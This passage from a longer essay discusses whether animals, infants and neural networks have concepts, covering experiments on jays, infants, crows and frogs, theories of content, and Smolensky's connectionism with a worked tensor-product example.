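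One reply is that a thinker's judgments need only be justified, whether or not she can justify them. Another is that she might identify her reasons without telling anybody. Donald Davidson argued for a similar conclusion on different grounds. He thought that nobody can have beliefs without understanding that beliefs can be false, and that this understanding requires language. Newen and Starzak (2022), in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, reject his argument because it makes human belief too intellectual and so holds animals to too high a standard. Their objection seems right at least for young children, who appear to believe many things before they can discuss whether a belief is false.

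A psychologist who uses the first test can therefore say that the jays have the concept of a worm, while McDowell can attribute the same searches to nonconceptual representations, and the two need not disagree about anything the birds do. In Ruhr University Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020), Starzak said that beliefs about spoiled worms and other food best explain the switch to peanuts. This conclusion settles whether the jays have the concept of a worm only if one also assumes that having a belief requires having the concepts in it.

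If concepts are reusable ways of thinking, recombination and detached use are the most relevant abilities to test. The language test measures an additional ability, defending a judgment. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds another requirement by defining concepts as recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thoughts. By that definition, the jays' searches would be evidence of concepts only if they were also evidence of conscious deliberation.

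### The drawbridge experiment

Infants too young to talk cannot pass the language test, so psychologists infer what they represent from how long they look at things. Babies tend to lose interest in a display they have seen many times, which psychologists call *habituation*. They tend to look longer when something new or unexpected happens.

The best-known experiment of this kind is Renée Baillargeon's (1987), on infants of three and a half and four and a half months. It had the following steps:

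1. The infants watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest.
2. The experimenter placed a box behind the screen, where the screen would hide it as it rose.
3. In the possible event, the screen rose and stopped after 112 degrees, when it reached the box.
4. In the impossible event, it rotated through the full 180 degrees, as if the box were no longer there.

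The four-and-a-half-month-olds looked longer at the impossible event, as did those of the younger infants who had habituated quickly. An interest in new movements alone would have made them look longer when the screen stopped early, because the impossible event repeated a movement they had already seen many times. Without a box, infants did not show this preference. Baillargeon concluded that infants understand that a hidden box still exists and that a screen cannot pass through it. Jean Piaget had held that infants do not understand that hidden objects still exist until they are several months older.

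Other psychologists proposed that the infants were just looking at the more interesting movement. In 1999 Susan Rivera, Ann Wakeley and Jonas Langer ran a version without the habituation stage. Infants again looked longer at the full rotation when a box was in the way, but their preference for it was about as large when there was no box. A liking for movement would explain both results.

That explanation fits Baillargeon's own data less well. Her infants had already seen the full rotation until they were bored with it, and those who saw no box did not prefer it afterwards. A liking for movement would have to have worn off in that group but not in the group that saw a box. Three papers in the journal *Infancy* in 2000 therefore developed another explanation. Infants who have not seen enough of something often prefer what is familiar to what is new. A box might make the scene interesting enough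 to revive a preference for the familiar 180-degree rotation, even if the infants did not realise that the box made this rotation impossible.

Baillargeon replied to these papers in the same journal. Her results with three-and-a-half-month-olds are hard to explain this way, because the effect appeared in the infants who habituated fastest, who should have been the least likely to want more of the familiar movement. But the original design can't completely separate the two explanations, because the impossible event was always the familiar one.

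In 2004 Su-hua Wang, Baillargeon and Laura Brueckner avoided the problem by showing four-month-olds only the test events, without habituating them first. The infants looked longer when a wide object disappeared completely behind a screen or inside a container that was too narrow for it. This is better evidence that young infants represent hidden objects than the drawbridge result alone, because there was no earlier display for them to prefer or be bored with, but it doesn't show whether those representations are concepts.

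### Three interpretations of the infants' expectations

In 1988, the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke credited infants with an early concept of an object and a simple form of physical reasoning. She holds that infants divide what they see into objects by a few principles: an object moves as a connected whole, has definite boundaries, keeps its shape, and does not affect other objects without touching them. She credited them with a concept because they also apply these principles to things they can no longer see.

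The nonconceptual interpretation starts from the same principles. Many psychologists think that infants and animals have separate systems for different subjects, such as physical objects and other agents, and that these systems evolved for particular purposes and exchange little information. If a four-month-old's representation of the box belongs to a system for tracking objects, she can use it to expect the screen to stop, but she may be unable to use it in thoughts about anything outside that system's subject. The representation would then violate the generality constraint and be nonconceptual.

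Susan Carey defends an intermediate position in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), where she calls these systems *core cognition*. Like perception, they are innate, limited to particular domains, and work in much the same way throughout life. Their representations are also probably more like pictures than sentences. But Carey regards their content as conceptual, because infants draw many inferences from it and it cannot be reduced to what things look or feel like. For example, "an object that still exists behind the screen" does not describe an appearance. Some philosophers reply that perception might also represent more than appearances, in which case such content would not show that core cognition is conceptual.

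Spelke's later work is closer to this intermediate position than her 1988 interpretation. In *Précis of What Babies Know* (2023), she describes six early systems of core knowledge as automatic and unconscious, and places them between perceptual systems and systems of explicit concepts and beliefs.

The three interpretations predict mostly the same behaviour in looking experiments, so it is more informative to test whether infants can use the same representation for other purposes. Piaget found that infants younger than about eight months do not search for a toy when someone covers it with a cloth. This seems to favour the nonconceptual interpretation, because if they know the toy is there, they apparently can't use that knowledge to get it. But they may just find it hard to plan two actions in a row, removing the cloth and then grasping the toy. When experimenters turn off the lights instead,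 infants of five or six months do reach for objects they can no longer see, which supports this simpler explanation.

Somewhat older infants can use what they have seen to choose an action suited to finding out more about an object. In 2015 Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed eleven-month-olds objects that seemed to break physical laws. Infants who had seen an object apparently pass through a wall tended to bang it on a surface when they got hold of it, while those who had seen one apparently float in the air tended to drop it. This behavior is hard to reconcile with the idea that their object representations serve only to track objects. But it does not show that four-month-olds have the same flexibility, or that the older infants could use these representations outside the physical domain, as the full generality constraint would require.

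### Analogue magnitudes and Weber's law

Infants, adults and many animals can estimate quantities without counting. In 2000 Fei Xu and Spelke showed six-month-olds a series of pictures that all had 8 dots, or all had 16, until the infants lost interest. They varied the size and position of the dots and controlled for how much area the dots covered. The infants then looked longer at pictures with the other number of dots, so they could tell 8 from 16. Six-month-olds did not distinguish 8 from 12 in the same kind of test.

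Six-month-olds fail to tell 8 dots from 12 because the ratio is too small, not because 12 is too large a number or a difference of 4 is too small. In later work with Sara Goddard, Xu and Spelke found that infants of this age could tell 16 from 32 but not 16 from 24, so the ratio has to be more than 3 to 2. By about ten months, infants can distinguish 8 dots from 12 but not 8 from 10.

This pattern is an example of *Weber's law*. The smallest difference that someone can notice between two quantities is a fixed fraction of their size. If she can just distinguish 10 from 12, she can just distinguish 100 from 120. One explanation is that the mind represents a number by an internal quantity, as a thermometer represents temperature by the height of a column. Psychologists call such a representation an *analogue magnitude*. Suppose that a number $n$ produces a noisy value with mean $n$ and standard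 deviation $wn$, where $w$ is a constant. If the noise is normally distributed and independent for each number, the probability of ordering $n_1$ and a larger number $n_2$ correctly is

$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{n_2-n_1}{w\sqrt{n_1^2+n_2^2}}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{r-1}{w\sqrt{1+r^2}}\right), \qquad r = \frac{n_2}{n_1}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The second expression depends only on the ratio $r$, as Weber's law requires.

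Beck (2011) argues in *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought* that some mental states violate the generality constraint and so have nonconceptual content. His main example is analogue magnitudes. To use numbers like those in the infant experiments, suppose an animal can order quantities only if their ratio is at least 2. It can represent that 16 is more than 8 and that 24 is more than 12. If these representations were made of concepts, the animal should be able to swap their parts and represent that 24 is more than 8 and that 16 is more than 12. It should manage the first easily, because the ratio is 3, but it cannot manage the second, because the ratio is only 1.33. The animal therefore seems to lack separate, reusable representations of "16" and "more than 12".

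One objection is that the animal may represent that 16 is more than 12 without being able to tell that it is. People can think that one twin is taller than the other even when they can't see any difference, because they can have another reason to think so, such as the twins' mother telling them. An animal whose only access to number is its noisy estimates has no other reason, so anyone making the objection needs some other evidence that the animal can have the thought.

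The noise model gives a better reason for doubt because it has no sharp limit. If $w$ were 0.4, the formula would give about 87% correct answers for 16 against 8, and about 69% for 16 against 12. The animal would still get the second comparison right more often than not, but an experiment with few trials might not detect this, and researchers could mistake unreliable performance for an inability. Some psychologists hold that the magnitude system represents precise numbers, with uncertainty about which one is present. If so, the animal can have the recombined thought but is often wrong about it.

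Others reply to Beck that animals could have concepts vaguer than our number concepts. An animal without the concept of exactly 16 might still have a concept of roughly 16, which overlaps with its concept of roughly 12. Its failure to compare them would then show only that "16" and "12" were the wrong words for what it represents. Beck answered his critics in 2014, but their objection is hard to rule out because the constraint applies only to concepts that a thinker has.

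Adults are a little slower to compare the numerals 12 and 16 than 8 and 16, but they almost never get the answer wrong. So Beck's argument gives good evidence that estimating quantities does not involve concepts like our concepts of 12 and 16. The evidence that estimating involves no concepts at all is weaker, and depends on treating a gradual loss of accuracy as an inability.

### Same and different in crows

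In 2015, Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported a possible case of animals passing a strong test. They first trained two hooded crows to choose whichever of two cards matched a sample card. They then showed the crows sample cards with two shapes on each. If the two shapes were the same, the correct choice was a card with a different pair of identical shapes. If they differed, the correct choice was a card with two other shapes that also differed from each other. The correct card therefore matched the sample only in the relation between its two shapes. Both crows chose well above chance without training on this new task, and they also succeeded with colours and sizes.

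In this task, the crow has to compare the relation on one card with the relation on another, which would be hard to do by memorising cards. A crow that represents the relation *same* can apply it to pairs it has never seen, the sort of recombination the generality constraint requires.

But the crows may have responded to how varied each card looked. A card with two identical shapes looks more uniform than a card with two different shapes, so a bird could match uniform cards to each other without thinking about sameness. Pigeons and baboons do rely on variety when they sort displays with many items. Using only two items per card makes this strategy harder but not impossible. Researchers could test this explanation by showing the items one at a time, or by presenting each pair as a sound and a picture, so that no single display looked uniform. The case for a concept would be stronger still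 if the crows could use the relation for something other than choosing cards, such as predicting where food will be.

The crows also had the cards in front of them throughout, so the experiment provides little evidence about detached use. The jays may do better on a test of detached use and worse on recombination. A creature's results on one test therefore do not reliably predict its results on another, even if one seems more demanding.

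### Representation without any concepts

Peacocke used the name *autonomy thesis* for the claim that a creature could represent the world without having any concepts at all. The thesis matters because psychologists explain the behaviour of animals and infants by describing how they represent their surroundings. If the thesis is false, a creature with no concepts has no such representations, and any explanation of its behaviour that relies on them is mistaken.

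On the weakest test, the thesis is almost certainly false, because any creature that represents something and acts on it already has a concept. On McDowell's test, the thesis is true if any creature without language represents anything. Those who accept his view of concepts can therefore argue that animals and infants have no concepts because they have no language, so if we can explain their behaviour only by ascribing representations to them, those representations must be nonconceptual. The argument fails if we can explain the behaviour well enough without ascribing representations.

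In 1992 Peacocke argued against the thesis, although he was one of the main defenders of nonconceptual content. His argument concerns the representation of space and has four steps:

1. A creature represents places in an objective world only if it has some grasp of its surroundings as existing independently of its present experience.
2. To have this grasp, it must be able to build up and revise a single representation of the layout around it, and to recognise a place when it returns there.
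3. To do that, it must also represent where it is itself and how its position changes.
4. Representing its own position requires at least a simple first-person concept, a way of thinking of itself as "I".

The second step excludes some impressive navigation. A desert ant that has wandered far in search of food can run straight back to its nest. But if someone moves it before it sets off, it runs in the direction and for the distance that would have taken it home from its original spot. An ant that navigated only this way would not need to recognise any place. A jay that returns to a hiding place is a better candidate for meeting Peacocke's condition.

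Bermúdez replied in 1994 and in later work that the fourth step is mistaken. He accepted that a creature cannot represent the layout of its surroundings without also registering its own position, but denied that this requires a concept of itself. When an animal runs towards a tree, for example, everything else in its field of view appears to move outwards from the tree. This pattern carries information about where the animal is heading, which the animal can use to steer without thinking about itself. It can therefore have what Bermúdez calls a nonconceptual point of view.

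Kristina Musholt agrees that perception carries such information, but denies that this makes it a form of self-consciousness, because it does not explicitly represent the perceiver. Her objection does not help Peacocke's original argument, because if the perceiver's position is only implicit in what she perceives, she needs no first-person concept to perceive it.

Peacocke accepted the autonomy thesis in 2002. He agreed with Bermúdez that a creature can meet his conditions for representing objective space without any first-person notion. In 2014 he described a kind of nonconceptual content that represents the subject in spatial relation to other things, and called it the "nonconceptual parent" of the first-person concept. On this account, representing one's location comes before thinking about oneself and helps explain how people come to do so.

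Peacocke was the main defender of the best-known argument against the thesis, but he has since changed his mind. This doesn't prove that any actual animal represents the world without concepts, because a simpler explanation might account for what a given animal does. For the jays, such an explanation would have to cover why equally hungry birds that see the same tray search for worms after 4 hours and for peanuts after 124.

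## Choosing words for what an animal or infant represents

A researcher has to choose words to report what a creature represents, even if the creature doesn't have our concept of it. The case philosophers have discussed most is the frog, which catches flies by flicking out its tongue.

### What the frog's eye detects

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded the activity of single fibres in the frog's optic nerve. They placed the frog facing the inside of a metal hemisphere and moved small objects across it with a magnet on the other side. They found four main types of fibre. One type responds to any sharp edge, another only to moving edges, and a third to a dimming of the light. The fourth type, which they called convexity detectors, responds to small dark objects.

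A convexity detector responds when a small dark object enters its part of the visual field, and keeps responding if the object stops there. It does not respond to the straight edge of a large dark object, and hardly at all to objects lighter than their background. Lettvin and colleagues waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog, and the detector did not respond. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

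In "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain", Lettvin and his colleagues were tempted to call one type of optic nerve fibre "bug perceivers". They showed the frog many different things, worked out what the ones that excited each type of fibre had in common, and named the type after the quality that excited it most. Researchers often label features of neural networks in much the same way.

The frog's behaviour is similarly selective. It will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move, but it will leap at almost any small moving object. So when it snaps, its visual state might represent a fly, food, or just a small dark moving thing. These descriptions differ over when the state is mistaken:

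| What sets off the snap | "fly" | "food" | "small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An edible fly | correct | correct | correct |
| An edible beetle | mistaken | correct | correct |
| A poisonous fly | correct | mistaken | correct |
| A rolling lead pellet | mistaken | mistaken | correct |

In a pond where every small dark moving thing is an edible fly, only the first row of the table ever occurs, so all three labels have the same precision and recall, however long anyone watches. An experimenter can separate the three properties by rolling pellets past the frog. But if the frog snaps at a pellet, one observer can say that it correctly detected a small dark moving thing, and another can say that it mistook the pellet for food. The experiment shows which properties the response depends on. Determining what the state represents also requires a theory of content.

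### Three theories of the frog's content

According to causal-informational theories, a state represents whatever reliably causes it. The simplest versions make mistakes impossible. Pellets as well as flies cause the frog's state, so it would represent "fly or pellet" and be correct in both cases. Fred Dretske tried to solve this problem by saying that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. But in the frog's habitat, the state indicates flies, food and small dark moving things equally well.

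Jerry Fodor proposed comparing the causal links to see which depends on the other. Flies set off the frog's response only because they are small, dark and moving. If small dark moving things no longer set it off, flies wouldn't either, but if flies became large and white, other small dark moving things still would. Fodor concluded that the frog's state represents small dark things. A critic can take the same reasoning further, since these things set off the response only by casting a certain pattern of light on the retina. Unless something blocks this step, the reasoning implies that the frog represents that pattern on its own retina.

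Ruth Millikan starts instead from the *consumer* of the state, the mechanism that uses it. In the frog, this is the mechanism that aims the tongue and snaps. Her theory has three steps:

1. Find out what the consumer did that helped the frog's ancestors survive. It caught food.
2. Ask what had to be true of the world, when the state was active, for the consumer to succeed in the normal way. There had to be food in front of the frog.
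3. Take that condition as the content.

The frog is therefore mistaken about the pellet, and would be even if pellets came to outnumber flies, because the content depends on the frog's evolutionary history. But the theory can assign contents that have little to do with what a creature can tell apart. In 1992 Paul Pietroski imagined animals called kimus, which climb a hill every morning because they like the red of the sunrise. The liking spread because the climb happens to keep them away from predators called snorfs. On Millikan's theory, the state that sends a kimu uphill seems to represent the absence of snorfs, although no kimu would recognise a snorf. A defender can accept this result, but then the description explains why climbing is useful, not what the kimu responds to.

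Karen Neander also appeals to evolution but looks at how the state is produced. On her account, a sensory state represents what the system has the function of responding to. Selection favoured frogs whose eyes and brains responded to small dark moving things, because those frogs got fed. The food value of a fly never affects the visual cells, so they cannot have the function of responding to it. Neander also denies that the state represents the light reaching the retina, because she argues that the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round.

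Neander's evidence comes largely from Jörg-Peter Ewert's experiments on toads. A strip that moves lengthwise, like a worm, makes a toad hunt, but the same strip moving sideways does not. Certain cells in the toad's midbrain also respond more strongly to the lengthwise movement. After damage to a neighbouring region, toads also snap at large objects that they would normally avoid. Neander's account counts this as a mistake, but not snapping at a pellet.

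Neander argues that content should fit physiologists' explanation of how a toad recognises prey, which is in terms of size, shape and movement. Millikan's "food" is more useful for explaining why snapping has kept frogs alive. For the fibres that Lettvin and colleagues recorded, the evidence favours "small dark moving thing", which correctly predicts the response to a pellet. "Food" may suit a later state better. Toads that have been stung by a bumblebee learn to refuse bumblebees, so something in the toad registers that snapping at one went badly. Lettvin and colleagues found that cells deeper in the frog's visual brain behave quite differently from the fibres, so the same words may not fit both. None of the three theories supports "fly", though most people would probably use that word.

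### The dog and the squirrel

A dog chases a squirrel and ends up barking at the foot of a tree. We naturally say that it believes the squirrel is up the tree. Donald Davidson had an argument against saying so, separate from his claim that believers must understand that beliefs can be false:

1. A belief is about squirrels only because of its place among the believer's other beliefs, for example that squirrels are animals and hide nuts.
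2. There must be endlessly many of these other beliefs, and most must be true. In Davidson's words, "too much mistake simply blurs the focus".
3. Dogs do not have that many beliefs about squirrels, or about anything else.

On one reading, Davidson's argument implies that dogs have no beliefs. Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, takes him to claim only that nobody could ever confirm that a creature without language thinks.

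The second step is the weakest. A belief about squirrels may well require some other beliefs, but Davidson gives no reason to require any particular number. Newen and Starzak point out that no sharp line separates a network of beliefs that is rich enough from one that is too poor. If so, a dog with a small network might still have beliefs, though with less definite contents.

Stephen Stich (1979) accepts that animals might have beliefs but denies that we can say what those beliefs are. He argues that we can report a belief in our words only if we share enough of the believer's background beliefs. A dog doesn't know that squirrels are animals or that trees are plants, so "the squirrel is up the tree" does not state what it believes. Any other English sentence would have the same problem.

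Newen and Starzak reply that this standard is too demanding even for people. If the content of a belief depends on all of someone's other beliefs, no two people ever believe exactly the same thing, yet we can still explain each other's behaviour. In an example they borrow, a boy named Davy comes home crying from his first day at school, and his mother says that he thinks the new Mexican teacher is too strict. This explains his tears even if Davy doesn't know that the teacher is Mexican.

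The example supports less than it seems to, because "the new Mexican teacher" picks out a particular woman whom Davy has met. The mother's report can be about the right person without using his way of thinking of her. Similarly, we can say of a particular squirrel that the dog believes it is up the tree. But this doesn't establish how the dog classifies the squirrel, or whether the dog would count a cat or a toy on a string as the same sort of thing.

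Newen and Starzak have a better answer to this problem. They argue that we understand a belief report relative to the abilities of the believer's group. When someone says that a three-year-old believes Uncle Bob will visit tomorrow, nobody assumes that she can define "uncle", but the report still explains why she is painting him a picture. Similarly, we can expect the dog to keep watching the branches and to leave if it sees the squirrel run across the lawn, but not to have beliefs about nuts. This works because most people know roughly what dogs and small children can do. With an unfamiliar animal, readers are more likely to assume that it has abilities like their own.

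The reply also requires that the creature use the state flexibly. When a predator approaches its nest, the piping plover pretends to have a broken wing and lures the predator away. The plover can learn that particular people are harmless, but once it identifies a predator near its nest, it always responds with the same display. Saying "the plover believes there is a predator nearby" would suggest that it could use this information for other purposes. Newen and Starzak contrast this with rats in an eight-armed maze. The rats can learn that ordinary food in one arm in the morning means chocolate in another arm at midday, and can revise what they have learned when the arrangement changes. It is less misleading to say that the rats have beliefs about the maze.

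### Beck's puzzle

Even if approximate reports are good enough for many purposes, it is odd that nobody can make them more precise. Beck (2013), in *Why we can't say what animals think*, asks why we cannot put animals' thoughts precisely into words if those thoughts have definite contents. Danón (2016), in *El pensamiento animal y su expresión lingüística*, gives the example of a dog digging up a bone. The dog presumably doesn't know that bones are parts of skeletons, so "bone" attributes too much to it. "Food" is too broad, because the dog prefers bones to vegetables and treats them differently. "Food" also attributes too much if our concept of food includes the idea that animals need it to survive.

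Beck considers four explanations, one of which is that researchers have not had enough time. He replies that forty years of experiments have taught us a great deal about animal minds but brought us no closer to sentences that state exactly what animals think. Forty years is not very long, so this is weak evidence that such sentences are impossible, but it does suggest that more data of the same kind may not be enough.

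Another explanation is that animals can't tell us what they think. Beck answers that experimenters can often do without speech. They can find out whether someone prefers pears to apples by offering her both several times and seeing which she takes. In The Next Web's *Human language stops us from understanding how animals think* (2019), he adds the case of Sarah, a chimpanzee. She chose a stick over a key when she saw a person struggling to reach bananas, and the key when she saw a person locked in a cage. Researchers disagreed about whether she had concepts of intention and belief. Researchers also taught Sarah a simple language, but they then had to work out what her words meant. Beck also thinks that adults can't find exact words for their own core representations, which are of the kind they share with infants and many animals, so if he is right, being able to speak does not solve the problem.

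A third possibility is that animals' contents are too unfamiliar for us to put into words. Beck objects that people learn to understand unfamiliar contents. A scholar who has spent years on Aristotle can use his word *eudaimonia* correctly, and a physics student eventually learns what "mass" means. Beck also argues that animals' contents aren't foreign to us, citing Susan Carey's evidence that humans share many core representations with other animals.

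Danón finds both objections unconvincing. The scholar can explain *eudaimonia*, but she may still have no English phrase that means the same, which is why translators use notes and long paraphrases. Danón uses Daniel Dennett's distinction between *expressing* a thought, which requires words with the same content, and *describing* it, which can include saying how it differs from anything our words express. Even if we share core representations with animals, those representations may divide up the world differently from our words.

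Beck prefers a fourth explanation, that animal thoughts have a non-linguistic format. We translate a sentence largely by translating its words, and he thinks animal thoughts have no parts that correspond to words. He compares them to the *Mona Lisa*. "A woman smirking slyly" fits the painting, but there are countless ways to smirk slyly. A list of the colour at every point would allow someone to reproduce the painting, but it would describe patches of colour, not a woman. Beck claims only that animals do not think in anything like human sentences, not that they think in pictures.

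### Testing the format explanation

Suppose an animal has a mental map with $n$ landmarks at positions $p_1, \dots, p_n$. The distance between any two of them is

$$d_{ij} = \lVert p_i - p_j \rVert,$$

so there are $n(n-1)/2$ distances. With ten landmarks, one could write 45 true sentences of the form "the stream is 40 metres from the nest". If the animal then corrects the position of one landmark, nine distances can change at once. Someone who had only the list might expect the animal to be able to revise one distance and keep the other 44, which the map generally does not allow. The format therefore explains why a true description can suggest the wrong way of updating.

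It does not explain why an exact description would be impossible. The 45 sentences describe the land, not marks on a map, so Beck's complaint about the list of colours doesn't apply to them. Together with a few compass directions, they specify the layout to any desired precision.

A thermometer's column represents a magnitude in a non-linguistic format, yet "21 degrees" expresses what it represents as precisely as the instrument allows. So if "about sixteen" does not exactly capture what an infant represents when she sees 16 dots, the analogue format alone cannot be the reason. We also don't know precisely which quantity her state represents or how wide a range it covers, whereas the thermometer's makers marked its scale.

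Danón gives another reason to doubt that format explains everything. When an exact description of a painting is impossible, a more general word still fits, as "woman" fits the *Mona Lisa*. With animals, a more general word often causes new problems. Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth played recordings of young vervet monkeys' screams to groups of adult females. The infant's mother tended to look towards the loudspeaker, while the other females often looked at her. The other females evidently connect her with her infant, but saying that they represent her as its "mother" suggests that they know about birth. "Relative" is more general but suggests that they know about family descent. Danón concludes that some difficulties come from format and others from differences in content.

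This is more plausible than Beck's single explanation, but both mainly concern how to express the monkeys' thoughts. Someone who only wants to describe those thoughts can use "mother" without implying that the monkeys understand birth, just as a theorist can say that a listener hears an augmented fourth. Crelier (2020) uses Dennett's distinction to argue that animal thoughts can be put into words. The remaining question is partly about evidence. The females might be tracking who gave birth to the infant, who nurses it or who spends most time with it, and observing an infant raised by another female could help to separate these possibilities. Halina (2024) notes in *Animal Minds* that the evidence in this field often fails to decide between hypotheses.

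### Ways of writing the description

The simplest option is to use a coarse word and warn readers where it doesn't fit. Infants, for example, represent "objects", but they apparently do not count a heap of sand as one. In 2002 Gavin Huntley-Fenner, Susan Carey and Andrea Solimando found that eight-month-olds could keep track of whether there were one or two solid things shaped like piles of sand, but could not do this with piles of real sand. The phrase "object, in the sense of something that holds together when it moves" is easy to understand and lets readers predict a good deal. However, people may quote the word without the warning. Hans-Johann Glock argues in *Animals, thoughts and concepts* that even simple ascriptions of thoughts to animals are incongruous, because our words bring conceptual connections that go beyond what the animal does.

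A researcher can avoid much of this by listing what the creature distinguishes. For the frog's convexity detector, the list would include that it responds to a small dark disc but not to a straight edge or a moving photograph. Such a list stays close to the evidence, and readers can check any label against the list. But they can't tell from it what would happen with an untested stimulus, or when the state would be mistaken. The list can also grow without limit, and Lettvin and colleagues preferred to name a quality partly because they thought it hardly possible to test every pattern. José Luis Bermúdez adds in *Ascribing Thoughts to Nonlinguistic Creatures Modes of Presentation* (2003) that even when we know which things a creature's world contains, the creature may apprehend the same state of affairs in many different ways.

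A formula is more precise than words when a state varies along a scale. The noise model for number predicts how often a creature will confuse any two quantities, including pairs that nobody has tested, and it does not require a choice between "sixteen" and "about sixteen". But the same equation could describe judgments of length or duration, so someone still has to say in words that $n$ is a number of dots.

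A map is a good way to describe what a creature represents about where things are. It shows which relations change together, without suggesting that the creature can think "the nest is not by the stream". But it leaves out anything that isn't spatial, such as how long ago a jay buried a worm, and a neatly drawn map can suggest more accuracy than the animal's representation has. Peacocke's scenario content is a more careful version of this approach. *Thoughts Animals Can Think* (2001) also covers nonspatial content by replacing sentences with Stalnaker's sets of possible worlds, or smaller situations, though these still leave out how the animal thinks of things.

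Researchers can combine these methods. For a jay searching a tray, they can mark the hiding place on a map, give the time since burial in hours, and use "worm" as a coarse word for the food. For the frog's convexity detector, the label "small dark moving thing, usually food in the wild" separates what the fibre responds to from why the response is useful. A reader of that label would expect the frog to snap at a pellet.

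## Testing whether a neural network has concepts

The label "small dark moving thing" can be accurate even if the frog has no concepts, and the same could be true of every label on a feature of a neural network. Unlike frogs, though, language models produce fluent sentences about almost any subject, which makes it tempting to credit them with concepts. Researchers can also read and change every activation inside them, which allows tests that nobody can run on a jay or an infant.

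### Smolensky's two levels

Connectionism models thinking with networks of simple connected units. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) distinguished two levels at which one can explain what such a network does. At the *conceptual level*, the elements of the explanation mean roughly what words mean, and match the concepts people consciously use to describe the task. At the *subconceptual level*, the elements are the activations of individual units, which stand for something much finer than these concepts. For example, in 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a network that put English verbs into the past tense. People describe this task with words like "go" and "went", but the network represented "go" as a large pattern over features of sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness".

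Smolensky hypothesised that exact laws hold only at the subconceptual level. A description in terms of concepts can still be useful, but it will be incomplete, informal or only approximately true. For example, a network he had built with Mary Riley answered questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when someone increases a resistance. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, it always found the right answer, as if Ohm's law were written down inside it. When the information it received was inconsistent, it gave an answer that satisfied as many of the circuit laws as possible and broke the rest. The statement that the network follows Ohm's law is therefore accurate only under ideal conditions.

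In a commentary published with the article, Stephen Stich argued for a more radical conclusion: if networks like these explain human thinking, ordinary talk of beliefs is mistaken rather than approximate. In 1990 he, William Ramsey and Joseph Garon illustrated the argument with a network that judged whether 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", were true. It stored all 16 answers in the same weights, so no separate part of it was the belief that dogs have fur. When they trained another network on the same sentences plus one more, its weights were quite different, and they saw nothing in the two networks that could count as a shared belief.

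This argument assumes that a belief has to be a separable part of the weights. But two calculators with different circuits can both store the number 7. Networks with different weights could likewise share a belief if a belief is a pattern of activation or a set of abilities.

### The cup of coffee

Smolensky's best-known example asks what in a network would represent coffee. Suppose a network describes scenes with six fine-grained features: an upright container, a porcelain surface, hot liquid, brown liquid touching porcelain, a burnt smell, and brown granules. To find coffee, one can take the pattern for a cup with coffee and subtract the pattern for an empty cup:

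$$(1,1,1,1,1,0) - (1,1,0,0,0,0) = (0,0,1,1,1,0)$$

The remainder is a hot brown liquid with a burnt smell. But one could also start from a can of ground coffee and subtract an empty can:

$$(1,0,0,0,1,1) - (1,0,0,0,0,0) = (0,0,0,0,1,1)$$

These two patterns for coffee share only the burnt smell. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, is about 0.41. A coffee tree or a man drinking coffee would give other patterns. All these patterns resemble one another to some degree, but no single vector is the symbol for coffee. If a researcher found only the pattern from the cup and labelled it "coffee", the label would have poor recall, because the pattern would be mostly absent when the coffee was in a can.

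How much the example proves depends on the choice of features. If the network also had a feature for anything made from coffee beans, all these patterns would include it, and that feature would be a good candidate for the symbol. Whether trained networks learn such features is an empirical question.

In "The Connectionist Construction of Concepts" (1990), Adrian Cussins argued that a theory whose basic elements are already symbols for concepts takes concepts for granted. The states of a neural network need not have conceptual content, so a connectionist theory that starts from them might explain how concepts develop out of something simpler. Cussins described nonconceptual content in terms of abilities. For example, a motorcyclist weaving through traffic knows how fast he is going in the sense that he brakes and swerves at the right moments, although he might be unable to tell a police officer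 his speed in miles per hour.

For Cussins, an ability comes closer to being a concept the less it depends on its bearer's particular situation. An animal that can find the stream only from its nest is further from having a concept of that place than one that can find it from anywhere in its territory. On this view, having a concept is a matter of degree. This suggests measuring in how many contexts and for how many tasks a network uses the same internal state, although it doesn't establish how many would be enough.

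### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised the most influential objection to connectionism. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this property of thought *systematicity*, and it is closely related to Evans's generality constraint. It is easy to explain if thoughts consist of symbols, because both thoughts then contain the same symbols in a different order. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that connectionists face a dilemma:

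1. If a network's representations have no parts that recur in this way, it is an accident when the network can represent both thoughts, and connectionism fails to explain something that is true of every human mind.
2. If the representations do have such parts, the network merely *implements* a symbol system, as a silicon chip implements a program, and a psychologist can ignore the network.

The coffee patterns are not much help with the first problem. If John's pattern changed with every context, being able to represent him as the one who loves would be no guarantee of being able to represent him as the one who is loved. Smolensky's better answer was the *tensor product representation*. It treats a structure as a set of *fillers*, the things in it, each paired with a *role*, the position it occupies. Every filler has a vector $\mathbf{f}$ and every role a vector $\mathbf{r}$, and the whole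 structure is the sum of their products:

$$\mathbf{E} = \sum_i \mathbf{f}_i \otimes \mathbf{r}_i$$

The product $\mathbf{f}\otimes\mathbf{r}$ is a table containing every entry of $\mathbf{f}$ multiplied by every entry of $\mathbf{r}$. Let John be $(1,2)$ and Mary $(3,1)$, and let the role of lover be $(1,1)$ and the role of loved one $(1,-1)$. Then "John loves Mary" is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

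and "Mary loves John" is

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

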